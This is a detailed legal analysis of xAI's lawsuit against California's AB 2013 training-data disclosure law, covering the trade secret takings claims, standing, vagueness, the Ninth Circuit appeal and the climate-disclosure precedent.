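A trade secret is an unusual kind of property. When someone copies it, the owner keeps the information but loses the advantage of using it while rivals can't. Publication ends that advantage permanently. A state can return land it has seized, but once xAI's rivals know the name of a dataset, the state can't make it secret again. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. The owner of a trade secret has no such monopoly, so a rival that works out the same thing independently is free to use it.

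The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. California defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has similar requirements and adds that others must not be able to find out the information easily by proper means.

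xAI seems to meet the requirement about effort comfortably. According to PPC Land, the complaint describes confidentiality agreements, storage locations known only to the staff who need them, and alerts when someone opens or moves certain datasets. In December xAI said that it would introduce permissions that expire after a set number of days. By its January motion, it said that it had.

Value is harder to show, and it varies by topic. Data sources are the best candidates. xAI predicts in its complaint that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same if the roles were reversed. But some sources are valuable for reasons other than secrecy. Grok is widely known to have learned from posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, and rivals can't freely use those posts just because they know about them. Public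 websites are not secret either, although xAI cites a 2006 decision that a novel combination of public information can be secret.

xAI also claims the size of its datasets as a secret, because a competitor that knew it could look for gaps in its own collection. An exact figure for each dataset might help with that. "Trillions of tokens" would not, and xAI has since told European readers that Grok 4.5 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

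Cleaning methods may be worth more than either, since a good filter can improve a model trained on pages that everyone has. But AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a developer to explain how it cleaned its data, and xAI argues in its own motion that the disclosure about cleaning would take its secrets only if developers had to answer with more than a "yes" or "no".

Dates are the weakest candidates for trade secrets. A date of first use might show how long a developer takes to turn new data into a product, but rivals can already see when each model came out. Neither of the two topics on dates is in the motion's list of topics that xAI says would expose its secrets.

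### Can a partial description give a secret away?

California responds that general descriptions reveal no trade secrets, and that xAI has not identified any secret they would reveal. Julius Hattingh of LawAI, a legal research organisation, finds this largely persuasive. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a company with a clever new rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule.

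xAI maintains that even a partial account of its sources would tip off competitors. A rival already knows what is in its own datasets, so it doesn't need a full inventory of xAI's. It only needs to notice what it lacks, and xAI says that competitors would then "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing".

How persuasive this argument is depends on how much detail the law requires. In the complaint, xAI asked whether it could give "the Internet" as a source or would have to list "state and federal court websites" or the "Library of Congress". A licensed source shows the problem more clearly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has licensed 412,000 old appeal briefs from a small legal publisher called Harrow & Finch. The developer could describe this source in at least three ways.

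| Description | What a rival would learn | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Licensed text" | Almost nothing, since large developers commonly license text | Yes, at a minimum |
| "Legal briefs licensed from a publisher" | That the developer thought briefs were worth paying for | Arguably |
| "Appeal briefs from the Harrow & Finch archive" | Whom to call | Unclear: "sources or owners" suggests yes, "high-level summary" suggests no |

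The middle description could give the idea of training on briefs to a rival that had trained on court opinions but had never thought of briefs. That rival would still have to find a publisher, check the quality of the collection and negotiate a price. A rival that already had briefs would learn very little.

With the full name, the rival could call Harrow & Finch the same afternoon. If the developer had an exclusive licence, the publisher would have to refuse, and the developer would lose little by naming it. If the licence was not exclusive, the developer's lead depended on nobody else thinking to ask for one. Even then, if the rival would have found the archive by itself within six months, the developer would lose at most six months' advantage.

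All three descriptions omit how the developer filtered the briefs and how heavily it relied on them. Pepperleaf also left out this kind of detail.

AB 2013 therefore threatens xAI's secrets mainly if California requires it to name sources that rivals don't know about and could acquire. The attorney general has some control over this. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepted the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why a similar summary would harm it more than theirs harmed them.

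### Two kinds of taking

In a per se taking, the government appropriates property and must pay for it, whatever its reasons. The Supreme Court found one in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) because a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, took away the growers' right to keep people out. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts it so severely that fairness requires payment.

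xAI argues that AB 2013 is a per se taking because a trade secret consists of little except the right to keep others out. There is some logic in this, but precedent is against it. In the takings part of the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug price case, Judge Koh refused to treat the disclosure of trade secrets as a per se taking. She noted that *Monsanto*, the only Supreme Court decision on the question, had used the test for regulatory takings. The drug manufacturers had relied on a rule about land that loses all its value, whereas xAI relies on *Cedar Point*, so the arguments differ slightly. But Koh also quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that "no one conceives of" ordinary disclosure requirements as physical takings. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won a per se claim over trade secrets.

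The test for regulatory takings comes from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over a proposed office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts consider whether the owner had reasonable expectations when it invested, how much economic harm the rule does, and what kind of government action it is. xAI's argument about tip-offs fits this test better than the per se test. Hattingh argues that a per se claim needs a direct connection between the disclosure and the secret, so a clue is not enough. Under *Penn Central*, a clue that saved rivals a lot of work could count as economic harm. xAI reserved the right in a footnote to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*.

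### What Monsanto could expect

Before Monsanto could sell its pesticides, it had to register them with the federal government, which required submitting health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to disclose some of this data. The Ninth Circuit explains that the Supreme Court's ruling depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

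| Date of submission | Law at the time | Could Monsanto reasonably expect secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | No rule on disclosure | No |
| 1972–1978 | EPA could not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After 1978 | EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No |

The Court considered expectations important enough to decide the case. After 1978 Monsanto knew the conditions and could choose to sell its pesticides only abroad. If it registered them in the United States anyway, it accepted disclosure as a condition of selling them there.

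For xAI, the equivalent dates are January 2024, when Irwin introduced AB 2013, and September 2024, when Newsom signed it. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when xAI could read the law and the deadline. It is hard to argue that publication of their data sources came as a surprise, except that xAI may have trained them partly on datasets it had gathered in 2023. (The dates of first use would show which ones.)

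xAI has a better claim for Grok-1, released to a limited group of users in November 2023. Although the company complains that the law reaches back to January 2022, it didn't start building models until the spring of 2023. The period in which it invested without any warning from this bill was therefore about ten months.

No statute promised xAI during those months that it could keep its data sources secret, so its position resembles Monsanto's before 1972. But Monsanto had already given its data to an agency, in an industry with a long history of regulation. xAI kept its information on its own servers and started when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so its expectation of secrecy is more reasonable than Monsanto's.

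California argued in the district court that although generative AI is new, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny", according to xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Oregon case. Hattingh agrees, noting that California already requires disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides. That history made some regulation of AI foreseeable, but it is weaker evidence that xAI should have foreseen a duty to publish its data sources. Hattingh also acknowledges that the idea of a voluntary exchange doesn't work well for xAI's older models, because the company can't retroactively keep them out of California.

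*Monsanto* also weakens two of xAI's other arguments, including its claim that AB 2013 serves no public use because it mainly benefits competitors. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that let the EPA use one company's data when considering rivals' applications, because this would spare the rivals duplicate research and bring products to consumers sooner.

The other argument is that a court should block AB 2013 because the state provides no way to pay. The Supreme Court refused to block the EPA, even for the data from 1972 to 1978, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. The Court applied the same principle to state and local governments in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). California's courts hear compensation claims when a public body takes property without paying, so xAI might have to publish before it can sue for compensation.

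xAI cited a 2023 decision by the federal appeals court for several Midwestern states about a Minnesota law that made manufacturers give away insulin. There the court let the companies seek an injunction because they would otherwise have had to sue again and again. A developer loses a published secret only once, so this fits xAI's situation less well. The company could argue more plausibly that nobody can put a reliable price on the secret.

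### Tobacco additives and drug prices

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is a more helpful precedent for xAI. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might improve public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, ruled for the companies. xAI quotes the lead opinion's view that a state seeking to destroy valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect", and emphasises that the companies won even though tobacco is heavily regulated.

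*Reilly* doesn't bind courts in California, and the ingredient lists in that case revealed much more than an AB 2013 summary does. A competitor with a ranked list of a cigarette's additives has much of what it needs to copy the flavour. Describing training data as "licensed text" is more like describing a cigarette's ingredients as "tobacco and flavourings", from which rivals would have learned nothing. *Reilly* would be more relevant if California required developers to name every source, though even then they wouldn't have to rank them.

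The drug manufacturers lost in *Stolfi*. PhRMA argued that Oregon would commit a taking every time it published, in the public interest, something a manufacturer had marked as a trade secret. The state had never published any of the thousands of claimed secrets it held. The Ninth Circuit held that manufacturers in a heavily regulated industry could not always expect secrecy, particularly because Oregon had recognised a public interest exception in its trade secret law since 1987. It also held that publishing part of a compilation might leave the rest valuable. Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed because of the 1987 exception.

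xAI used the economic part of this ruling in its motion, but misquoted it. Koh had written that publishing a secret consisting of a single piece of data "may entirely extinguish" its value. xAI left out "may", which made a possibility sound like a rule.

*Stolfi* helps California on partial disclosure but less on other points. PhRMA had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking, whereas xAI only has to prove its own case. AB 2013 has no equivalent of Oregon's confidentiality claims, and it requires publication without anyone first deciding that the public needs a particular secret. SB 53 does let developers redact trade secrets. Generative AI also lacks the drug industry's long history of regulation.

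Another question is whether selling a product is a privilege for which a state can demand secrets in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a similar idea when the government wanted 47 per cent of a raisin crop in exchange for letting the growers sell the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto*, which involved pesticides, as a case about hazardous products. Koh put prescription drugs in the same category as pesticides. A chatbot falls somewhere between hazardous products and ordinary goods like raisins, so it is unclear which precedent applies.

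PhRMA also raises the takings issue in its petition to the Supreme Court. According to SCOTUSblog, it asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. Scherer (2026) noted in a June comment, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, that the dispute could affect other regulated sectors. xAI told the justices that even Coca-Cola's formula would be at risk under the Ninth Circuit's approach. xAI's claim goes too far, since Koh relied on several features of Oregon's law and left open whether a particular disclosure could be a taking. But a ruling for PhRMA would remove one of California's answers to xAI.

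### What xAI left out

Bernal did not have to decide most of this, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. In the Ninth Circuit, the owner of a trade secret has to describe it in enough detail to separate it from general knowledge in the field. PPC Land reported that Bernal pointed to the complaint's statement that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". xAI said that the differences between datasets were what mattered, but it did not allege that its own were unique, that they were notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

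The motion has the same weakness. xAI begins one key sentence with "So long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not", without quite saying that it does. It was more direct on 26 March, 22 days after the order, when its Supreme Court brief in a different case referred to "the unique datasets it uses" and their "unique combination". The brief supplies one of the missing allegations but still doesn't identify a dataset.

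If Bernal meant that xAI had to prove its data was unique, he asked for too much. Two companies can independently hold the same trade secret, so long as it is not generally known. xAI would also struggle to prove uniqueness, because its rivals keep their datasets secret. But it could have alleged that it had a valuable source that, as far as it knew, few others used. Bernal's objection is more reasonable if he meant that xAI had given him nothing to compare with common practice.

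### Proving a secret without publishing it

Court filings are normally public, so if xAI had named its best data source in the complaint, it would have destroyed the secret it was trying to protect. But courts can let a party file a document under seal, which means the judge reads the full version and the public gets one with the sensitive parts blacked out. In a case like this one, xAI would have to give compelling reasons for secrecy, and protecting a trade secret usually qualifies.

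A protective order can also restrict who sees the material on the other side. The complaint cites cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity in which courts marked training data "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only", according to PPC Land. xAI cited these orders as evidence that such data is valuable. They are weak evidence that a short summary of the data is valuable, but they show how xAI could prove its claim while keeping the data confidential. California is also a safer recipient than a competitor, since the attorney general doesn't develop AI products.

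xAI could name a few datasets under seal and have an engineer explain how much worse Grok performs without them. An expert could then say whether other developers were known to use the same sources. This would carry some risk of a leak, and the judge would have to write a public opinion without giving the secrets away, but courts do this regularly in disputes between companies.

Even with a sealed filing, xAI would still have to show that AB 2013 makes it publish the secret. If xAI described a filtering rule in detail, Bernal might well agree that it was a trade secret, but California could reply that the summary doesn't have to include it. The summary might have to say that xAI trains on legal documents, but that is hardly a secret. The company's strongest evidence would be a little-known source like the Harrow & Finch archive, which rivals could license as soon as they learned its name,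 together with a statement from California that "sources or owners" means names.

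## Could xAI sue before any enforcement, and is the law too vague to follow?

xAI sued before California had taken any action against it. Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing. It must show that it has suffered an injury or soon will, that the defendant is the cause, and that a court order could provide a remedy. California argued that xAI lacked standing, but Bernal disagreed.

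### Suing before the state acts

A threat of enforcement can count as the injury needed to sue. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police threatened to arrest a man if he didn't stop handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War at a Georgia shopping centre. The Supreme Court held that he didn't have to be arrested before challenging the law. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the plaintiff must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of enforcement.

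A threat of enforcement can be too remote to support a lawsuit. In *Thomas v. Anchorage Equal Rights Commission* (2000), the Ninth Circuit would not decide a suit by Alaskan landlords who objected on religious grounds to renting to unmarried couples, because no tenant had complained about them and no official had threatened to act.

Nobody had threatened xAI directly either, but its position was stronger. PPC Land reports that Bernal relied on xAI's partial compliance, its evident wish to disclose no more, and California's refusal to rule out enforcing the law against it. The Ninth Circuit had already held, in *California Trucking Association v. Bonta* (2021), that such a refusal is strong evidence of a credible threat. xAI could show cause and remedy more easily, because Bonta can enforce AB 2013 through an unfair competition suit and a court can order him not to. That order might not stop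 a district attorney from suing, but a remedy for part of a plaintiff's injury is enough.

After the February hearing, Bernal requested a supplemental filing, apparently about the state's enforcement plans. xAI told him that the state's answer fell short, according to Weld (2026) in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*.

California had good tactical reasons not to say whether it would accept xAI's December disclosure, even though its silence helped xAI get into court. If the state had promised to accept the disclosure, xAI would have lost much of its argument for standing. But that promise would also have set a low standard for every other developer and made it harder for the state to argue that the summaries help consumers. If the state had rejected the disclosure, the threat to xAI would have been obvious.

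The silence also somewhat supports the claim that AB 2013 is too vague. A developer can reasonably wonder what the law requires if the official who enforces it won't say whether an existing summary complies.

### When a law is too vague

Under the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee, a law is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. Different things annoy different people, so nobody could know in advance what was illegal. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when police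 asked, because it let each officer decide what was credible.

A law can pass this test without being precise. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulations that carry only civil penalties, partly because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. They tolerate less when a law affects speech, and xAI relied on cases requiring such laws to have "narrow specificity". AB 2013 regulates both business and speech, so both lines of cases are relevant. In January, Goodwin noted that developers had no guidance on how detailed their summaries had to be, so asking the regulator would not have helped much then. California argued that the statute itself provides "sufficient guidance" (quoted in MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*, 2026).

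Vagueness claims against California's technology laws sometimes succeed. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the March 2025 injunction against the state's design code for children's online services. It lifted the injunction against the code as a whole but kept it for the restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) because those restrictions were vague. They used tests such as whether something was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. Two careful companies could disagree completely about how to apply that test, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether they bought a dataset.

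### xAI's objections and the judge's answers

xAI complained that it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages. In the passages The Volokh Conspiracy published, Bernal conceded that the term might not be "the picture of clarity standing alone", but he pointed out that a precise list of required information follows it. This is only a partial answer. The list tells a developer which topics to cover, whereas xAI was asking how much to write about each one.

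The vagueness problem is clearest in the requirement to describe "how the datasets further the intended purpose". xAI asked whether it had to disclose its internal strategy for valuing each dataset or could simply write that the data makes its models more effective. Both answers would fit the wording, but only the first would interest a rival. xAI's similar question about copyright is easier to resolve, because a plain "yes" is probably enough.

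The law also does not define "dataset" or "data point". xAI asked whether each website and each byte counted separately, or whether a developer could treat public information on the internet as one broad category. Bernal replied that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards.

xAI could certainly define the word. In its motion it described datasets as collections of stored information used to develop and train AI systems, and its examples ranged from a spreadsheet of addresses to the notes, photos and voicemails on a phone. But people can use a word easily and still disagree about how to count the things it refers to, as anyone who has argued over whether a flat has three rooms or four will know. Almost any pile of files fits xAI's definition, and so does each half of the pile. Bernal's answer is weaker still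 for "data point", because his remark about easy use concerned only "dataset".

xAI objected as well to the words "including, but not limited to", which introduce the twelve topics. It argued that a developer could cover all twelve and still not know what else California might demand. Bernal cited a Ninth Circuit rule that criteria are not vague just because they come without a set of factors. If a law with no list can be clear enough, he reasoned, a law with an incomplete list probably is too.

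The comparison is imperfect because factors guide an official's decision, while AB 2013's list tells a company what it must publish, and omitting a required item breaks the law. Still, the risk to xAI is mostly theoretical. If California penalised a developer for omitting a thirteenth topic that the law doesn't mention, the developer could argue that it had no fair notice, and it would have a good chance of winning.

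xAI's best objection concerns two words that appear close together in section 3111. The section requires documentation about data used "to train" a system, but the summary must cover datasets used in the system's "development". According to xAI, developers use far more datasets in development than in training. Suppose engineers tried a collection of film subtitles in an early experiment, found that it made the model worse and dropped it. They arguably used the subtitles in developing the model, though the finished version never learned from them. Courts usually assume that legislators who use two different words mean two different things.

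Bernal didn't choose between the readings because, he wrote, he would need a better record of what the Legislature intended and how the industry uses the terms. There is a reasonable case for the narrower reading, because the summary is one part of the documentation about training data, and a part shouldn't cover more than the whole. The objection may also show that the law is ambiguous rather than vague. Nobody could have worked out a standard for "annoying" from the Cincinnati ordinance, but AB 2013 has two fairly clear meanings here, and a court can pick one. It would still be unfair to fine a developer for following the other meaning before the court decided.

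Finally, xAI questioned whether it would have to make disclosures for systems it licensed from other companies, or for systems others had developed and it had incorporated and optimised. Bernal answered that xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. A section of xAI's motion, headed "xAI Develops Its Own Generative AI Systems", suggested that it did not.

### Why the as-applied form mattered

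Bernal wrote that xAI had been "clear" that it was bringing an as-applied challenge, not a facial one. But xAI argued in its January motion that AB 2013 was vague "both facially and as applied". It may have narrowed the claim in its reply or at the hearing.

In an as-applied challenge, xAI had to show that the law was unclear about something xAI actually does, but much of its argument was about the difficulties developers face in general. It could have told Bernal, for example, that it had trained on subtitles in an experiment, dropped them before release and didn't know whether to mention them. That would have revealed a little about its methods, but xAI could have asked to file the details under seal.

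A facial challenge might not have gone much better. xAI cited *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) for its argument about arbitrary enforcement, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the vagueness claims in that case, which were brought by people on the government's No Fly List. The court looked first at how the criteria applied to those people, because someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't normally complain that its application to others is unclear. AB 2013 clearly covers xAI, which builds its own chatbot and offers it to the public. Some of the law's questions are also clear, such as whether xAI bought or licensed data.

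Bernal acknowledged that later evidence might require a different result. The most useful evidence would probably be about how engineers use the disputed terms. If three experts counted 1, 12 and 300 datasets in the same files, xAI could answer his point about industry standards. Legislative intent can be studied now, since the committee analyses and earlier versions of the bill are public.

### A fine-tuned open-weight model

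Suppose a small company downloads another firm's open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 18,000 case notes from veterinary practices, and offers the result to pet owners as a free chatbot. Under the law's text, if the notes materially changed how the model performs, the company is a developer and must describe them. The firm that made the original model must publish its own disclosure if it offered that model to Californians.

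What counts as a material change is less clear. A model that becomes much better at recognising kidney disease in cats has surely changed materially, but one that only sounds friendlier may not have. Even without a material change, the company might count as a developer because it designed or coded the chatbot service around the model.

It is less clear whether the company must also describe the data used to develop the original model. The phrase "used by the developer" in section 3111 suggests not, but the requirement to summarise the datasets used in the system's development omits "by the developer", and the original model's data was certainly used in that development. This difference in wording, which xAI complained about, could therefore matter more to this company than to xAI.

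The narrower reading is more sensible, because the company may be unable to find out what the original firm used. If that firm published only "trillions of tokens" from the public web, the company can't add much. A careful company would describe its own data, name the original model and link to that model's summary if there is one. Under this reading, a company that licensed a model and didn't train it further would have no data of its own to describe, which would largely answer xAI's question about licensed systems.

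### One web crawl, forty subsets

Suppose a developer copies 3 billion web pages between January and June 2025. It discards 1.8 billion as spam or duplicates and sorts the remaining 1.2 billion by subject into forty subsets, such as recipes, court opinions and football reports. Some pages belong in more than one subset, so their sizes add up to 1.5 billion pages. Does the developer have one dataset or forty?

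For most topics the answer makes no difference.

| Topic | If it is one dataset | If it is forty |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public web | Public web |
| Number of data points | 1–5 billion pages | 1–5 billion pages |
| Copyright | Includes protected material | Includes protected material |
| Cleaning | Yes, to remove spam and duplicates and sort by subject | Yes, to remove spam and duplicates and sort by subject |
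| Collection period | January to June 2025 | January to June 2025 |
| Purpose | General knowledge | Up to forty different purposes |
| First use | One date | Up to forty dates |

The original crawl, the pages that survived and the total for the subsets all fall within the range of 1 to 5 billion. The source would also be the same for all three, unless California wanted the names of websites. LawAI describes the law as requiring only "general sources and characteristics of training data". Under that description, "the public web" would be a sufficient answer, but the statute's wording is "sources or owners", without "general".

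The number of datasets matters when the developer explains their purpose, and lawyers already describe this requirement differently. McConihe and Cohen (2026), of the law firm Mintz, write that a summary must explain how "each dataset" furthers the system's purpose, while LawAI refers to "datasets" collectively. The statute also refers to them collectively, and legislators had dropped an earlier version that required a description of each dataset. The developer could therefore make a good case for one general statement. It would have a strong reason to prefer that, since forty separate explanations would show rivals which subjects it thought worth separating and why.

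Dates of first use are harder to report. If the developer trained on the court opinions in August and the football reports in November, August would be the correct date for the crawl as a whole but not for the football reports. The developer could give both months as a range, although the law doesn't expressly allow ranges for dates.

The text also leaves unclear whether the law covers the 1.8 billion discarded pages. The chatbot never learned from them, so they probably don't count as training data. But developers often build their filters by training a smaller model on examples of good and bad pages. If this developer used some of the discarded spam this way, the spam helped it develop the chatbot, even though the chatbot itself was not trained on that spam.

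## What has happened on appeal?

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal, No. 26-1591, in Pasadena on 18 November 2026. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The judges are deciding only whether Bernal should have suspended AB 2013 for xAI while the lawsuit continues.

### From the notice of appeal to the hearing

xAI appealed on 17 March, 13 days after Bernal's order, and filed its opening brief on 14 May. It renewed all three constitutional claims and called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California responded on 15 July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

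Federal rules require an amicus to file within seven days after the side it supports files its brief, so California's supporters had until 22 July. CAIDP, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the coalition led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed briefs for the state. xAI filed its reply on 4 September.

The briefing was slow for an appeal about an injunction. The Ninth Circuit's rules normally allow each side 28 days for its main brief. xAI filed its brief 58 days after its notice of appeal, and California filed its own 62 days after that. Lawyers in big cases often ask for more time, but the delay doesn't help xAI, which says it faces irreparable harm.

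Bernal paused the case in his own court, but the law remains in force. An appeals court can suspend a law while it considers an appeal, as the Ninth Circuit did in November 2025 for one of California's climate disclosure laws. No such order covers AB 2013. xAI released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 during the appeal. If either was a new system or a substantial modification, the company had to post documentation before offering it to Californians.

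### The oral argument

The argument lasted 46 minutes. The panel was Judges Johnnie Rawlinson, Danielle Forrest and a Judge Smith. Two of the court's judges have that surname. If this was Milan Smith, the panel included the judge who wrote *X Corp. v. Bonta*, xAI's best precedent.

Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is probably the hardest question for California, and it echoes the footnote in *X Corp.* about managers' political affiliations. To answer it well, California would need a limit that allows questions about datasets but not about, say, the researchers' politics.

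Rawlinson raised citizens' interest in knowing what goes into AI models. That sounds more sympathetic to the state and counters xAI's suggestion that the information has no value to anyone. But it carries the same risk for California as the Knight Institute's argument about citizens, because the state's case for a lenient test depends on people's interest as customers rather than as citizens.

Neither question shows how the judge who asked it will vote. Judges often ask the hardest questions of the side they expect to support, because they will have to defend its position in a written opinion.

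### How the judges review the order

The Ninth Circuit overturns a trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction only if the judge abused his discretion. Any decision based on a mistake of law counts as an abuse of discretion, even if there was no misconduct. The panel decides legal questions without deferring to Bernal's view, but it accepts his findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Where he applied the correct rule to the facts, it asks only whether the result was illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record, which is a much easier standard for a trial judge to meet than the one for legal questions.

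Most of the speech claim raises questions of law, including whether the summaries are commercial speech, whether *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* applies, and who bears the burden of proof. Bernal's reasoning is weakest on the burden of proof. A panel might defer to him on how much evidence there was, but not on whether the missing evidence should count against xAI or the state.

Bernal's trade secrets ruling is less likely to be reversed, because it depends mainly on how little xAI told him about its datasets. The panel could still reverse him if it thought he wrongly required xAI to prove its data was unique. The vagueness claim involves both law and fact, since the meaning of a statute is a legal question but Bernal wanted evidence about how engineers use its terms.

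The panel works from the record Bernal had, so xAI can't repair its trade secrets claim with the statement about its "unique datasets" that it made to the Supreme Court three weeks after his order. It is less clear whether the panel can consider the research cited in the amicus briefs. Appeals judges rarely accept new evidence about the parties, but they often cite published studies about the world in general.

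### The climate disclosure ruling

On 9 November, nine days before the xAI argument, another Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a free speech challenge to two California climate laws. It is the court's most recent major ruling on what a state can make companies disclose. It came after the last brief in xAI's case, so the parties could comment on it in writing only in letters of up to 350 words.

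One of the laws, SB 253, applies to companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. It requires them to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year in three categories, called scopes. Scope 1 is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a supermarket's diesel lorries. Scope 2 is emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys, such as the electricity for the supermarket's freezers. Scope 3 is other indirect emissions up and down the supply chain, such as methane from the cows that supply the supermarket's milk.

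The other law, SB 261, applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Every two years, they must post a report on their websites about the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about those risks. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes an estimate that about 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261. In that order, Judge Otis Wright, a colleague of Bernal's, refused to block either law.

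Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the appeal ruling, which upheld part of Wright's order and reversed the rest.

| | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 | Climate risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of speech | Commercial | Non-commercial | Non-commercial |
| Test | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Likely to survive? | Yes | No | No |
| Can California enforce it for now? | Yes | No | No |

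Nguyen treated the Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations and are relevant to potential investors. She wrote that they "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026), since high emissions may mean a greater risk of poor returns. No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

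She applied intermediate scrutiny and, like Koh in the Oregon drug price case, did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. She found that California had substantial interests in giving investors information that companies already had and in reducing emissions. For the interest in reducing emissions, she relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent where governments required Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

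She rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech. California argued that some companies advertised themselves as greener than they were, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone.

A supermarket's Scope 3 emissions include those from cows it doesn't own. Nguyen held that emissions by so many outsiders were "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and to investment in it for the reports to count as commercial speech. She therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed it. Companies would have to collect figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and she thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the reports. The state also had no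 relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions.

The choice of test strongly affected how she treated one alternative. The business groups argued that California could estimate emissions itself instead of making companies report them. She found this was not enough to defeat the Scope 1 and 2 requirements under intermediate scrutiny, but she counted it against the Scope 3 requirement under strict scrutiny.

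**Climate risk reports.** SB 261 fared worst, with all three judges agreeing that it probably violated the First Amendment. It would have required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to explain how climate change should affect their plans. Nguyen called these disclosures "subjective ideological assessments" and thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

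Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws completely. The panel told Wright to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If he decides that it can't, Scopes 1 and 2, which survived the ruling, could also fall. The first reports were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling.

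### What the ruling suggests for AB 2013

The xAI panel can't simply disagree with Nguyen, because a published Ninth Circuit opinion binds later three-judge panels unless a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court displaces it. WilmerHale put the deadline for asking a larger panel to rehear the climate case at around 23 November. If the court agreed to rehear it, the opinion would normally lose its force as precedent.

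While it stands, the ruling mostly helps California on the choice of test. Koh's phrase "product-specific economic information" fitted prices better than training data. Emissions aren't prices either, but Nguyen found that emissions reports were commercial because of what an investor could learn from them. California can make the same argument about what someone choosing a chatbot could learn from its training data. The ruling also treats a gap between what companies know and what the people dealing with them know as a substantial reason to require disclosure, which describes the state's aim better than "consumer curiosity".

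It also gives California an answer to Forrest's question. Under Nguyen's reasoning, a state can require a company to disclose facts about its own operations that are relevant to a transaction, but it needs a far stronger justification to demand opinions, political judgements or facts about other people's conduct. A state could therefore ask a developer how large a dataset is and whether the developer paid for it, but would need the stronger justification to ask about its managers' politics.

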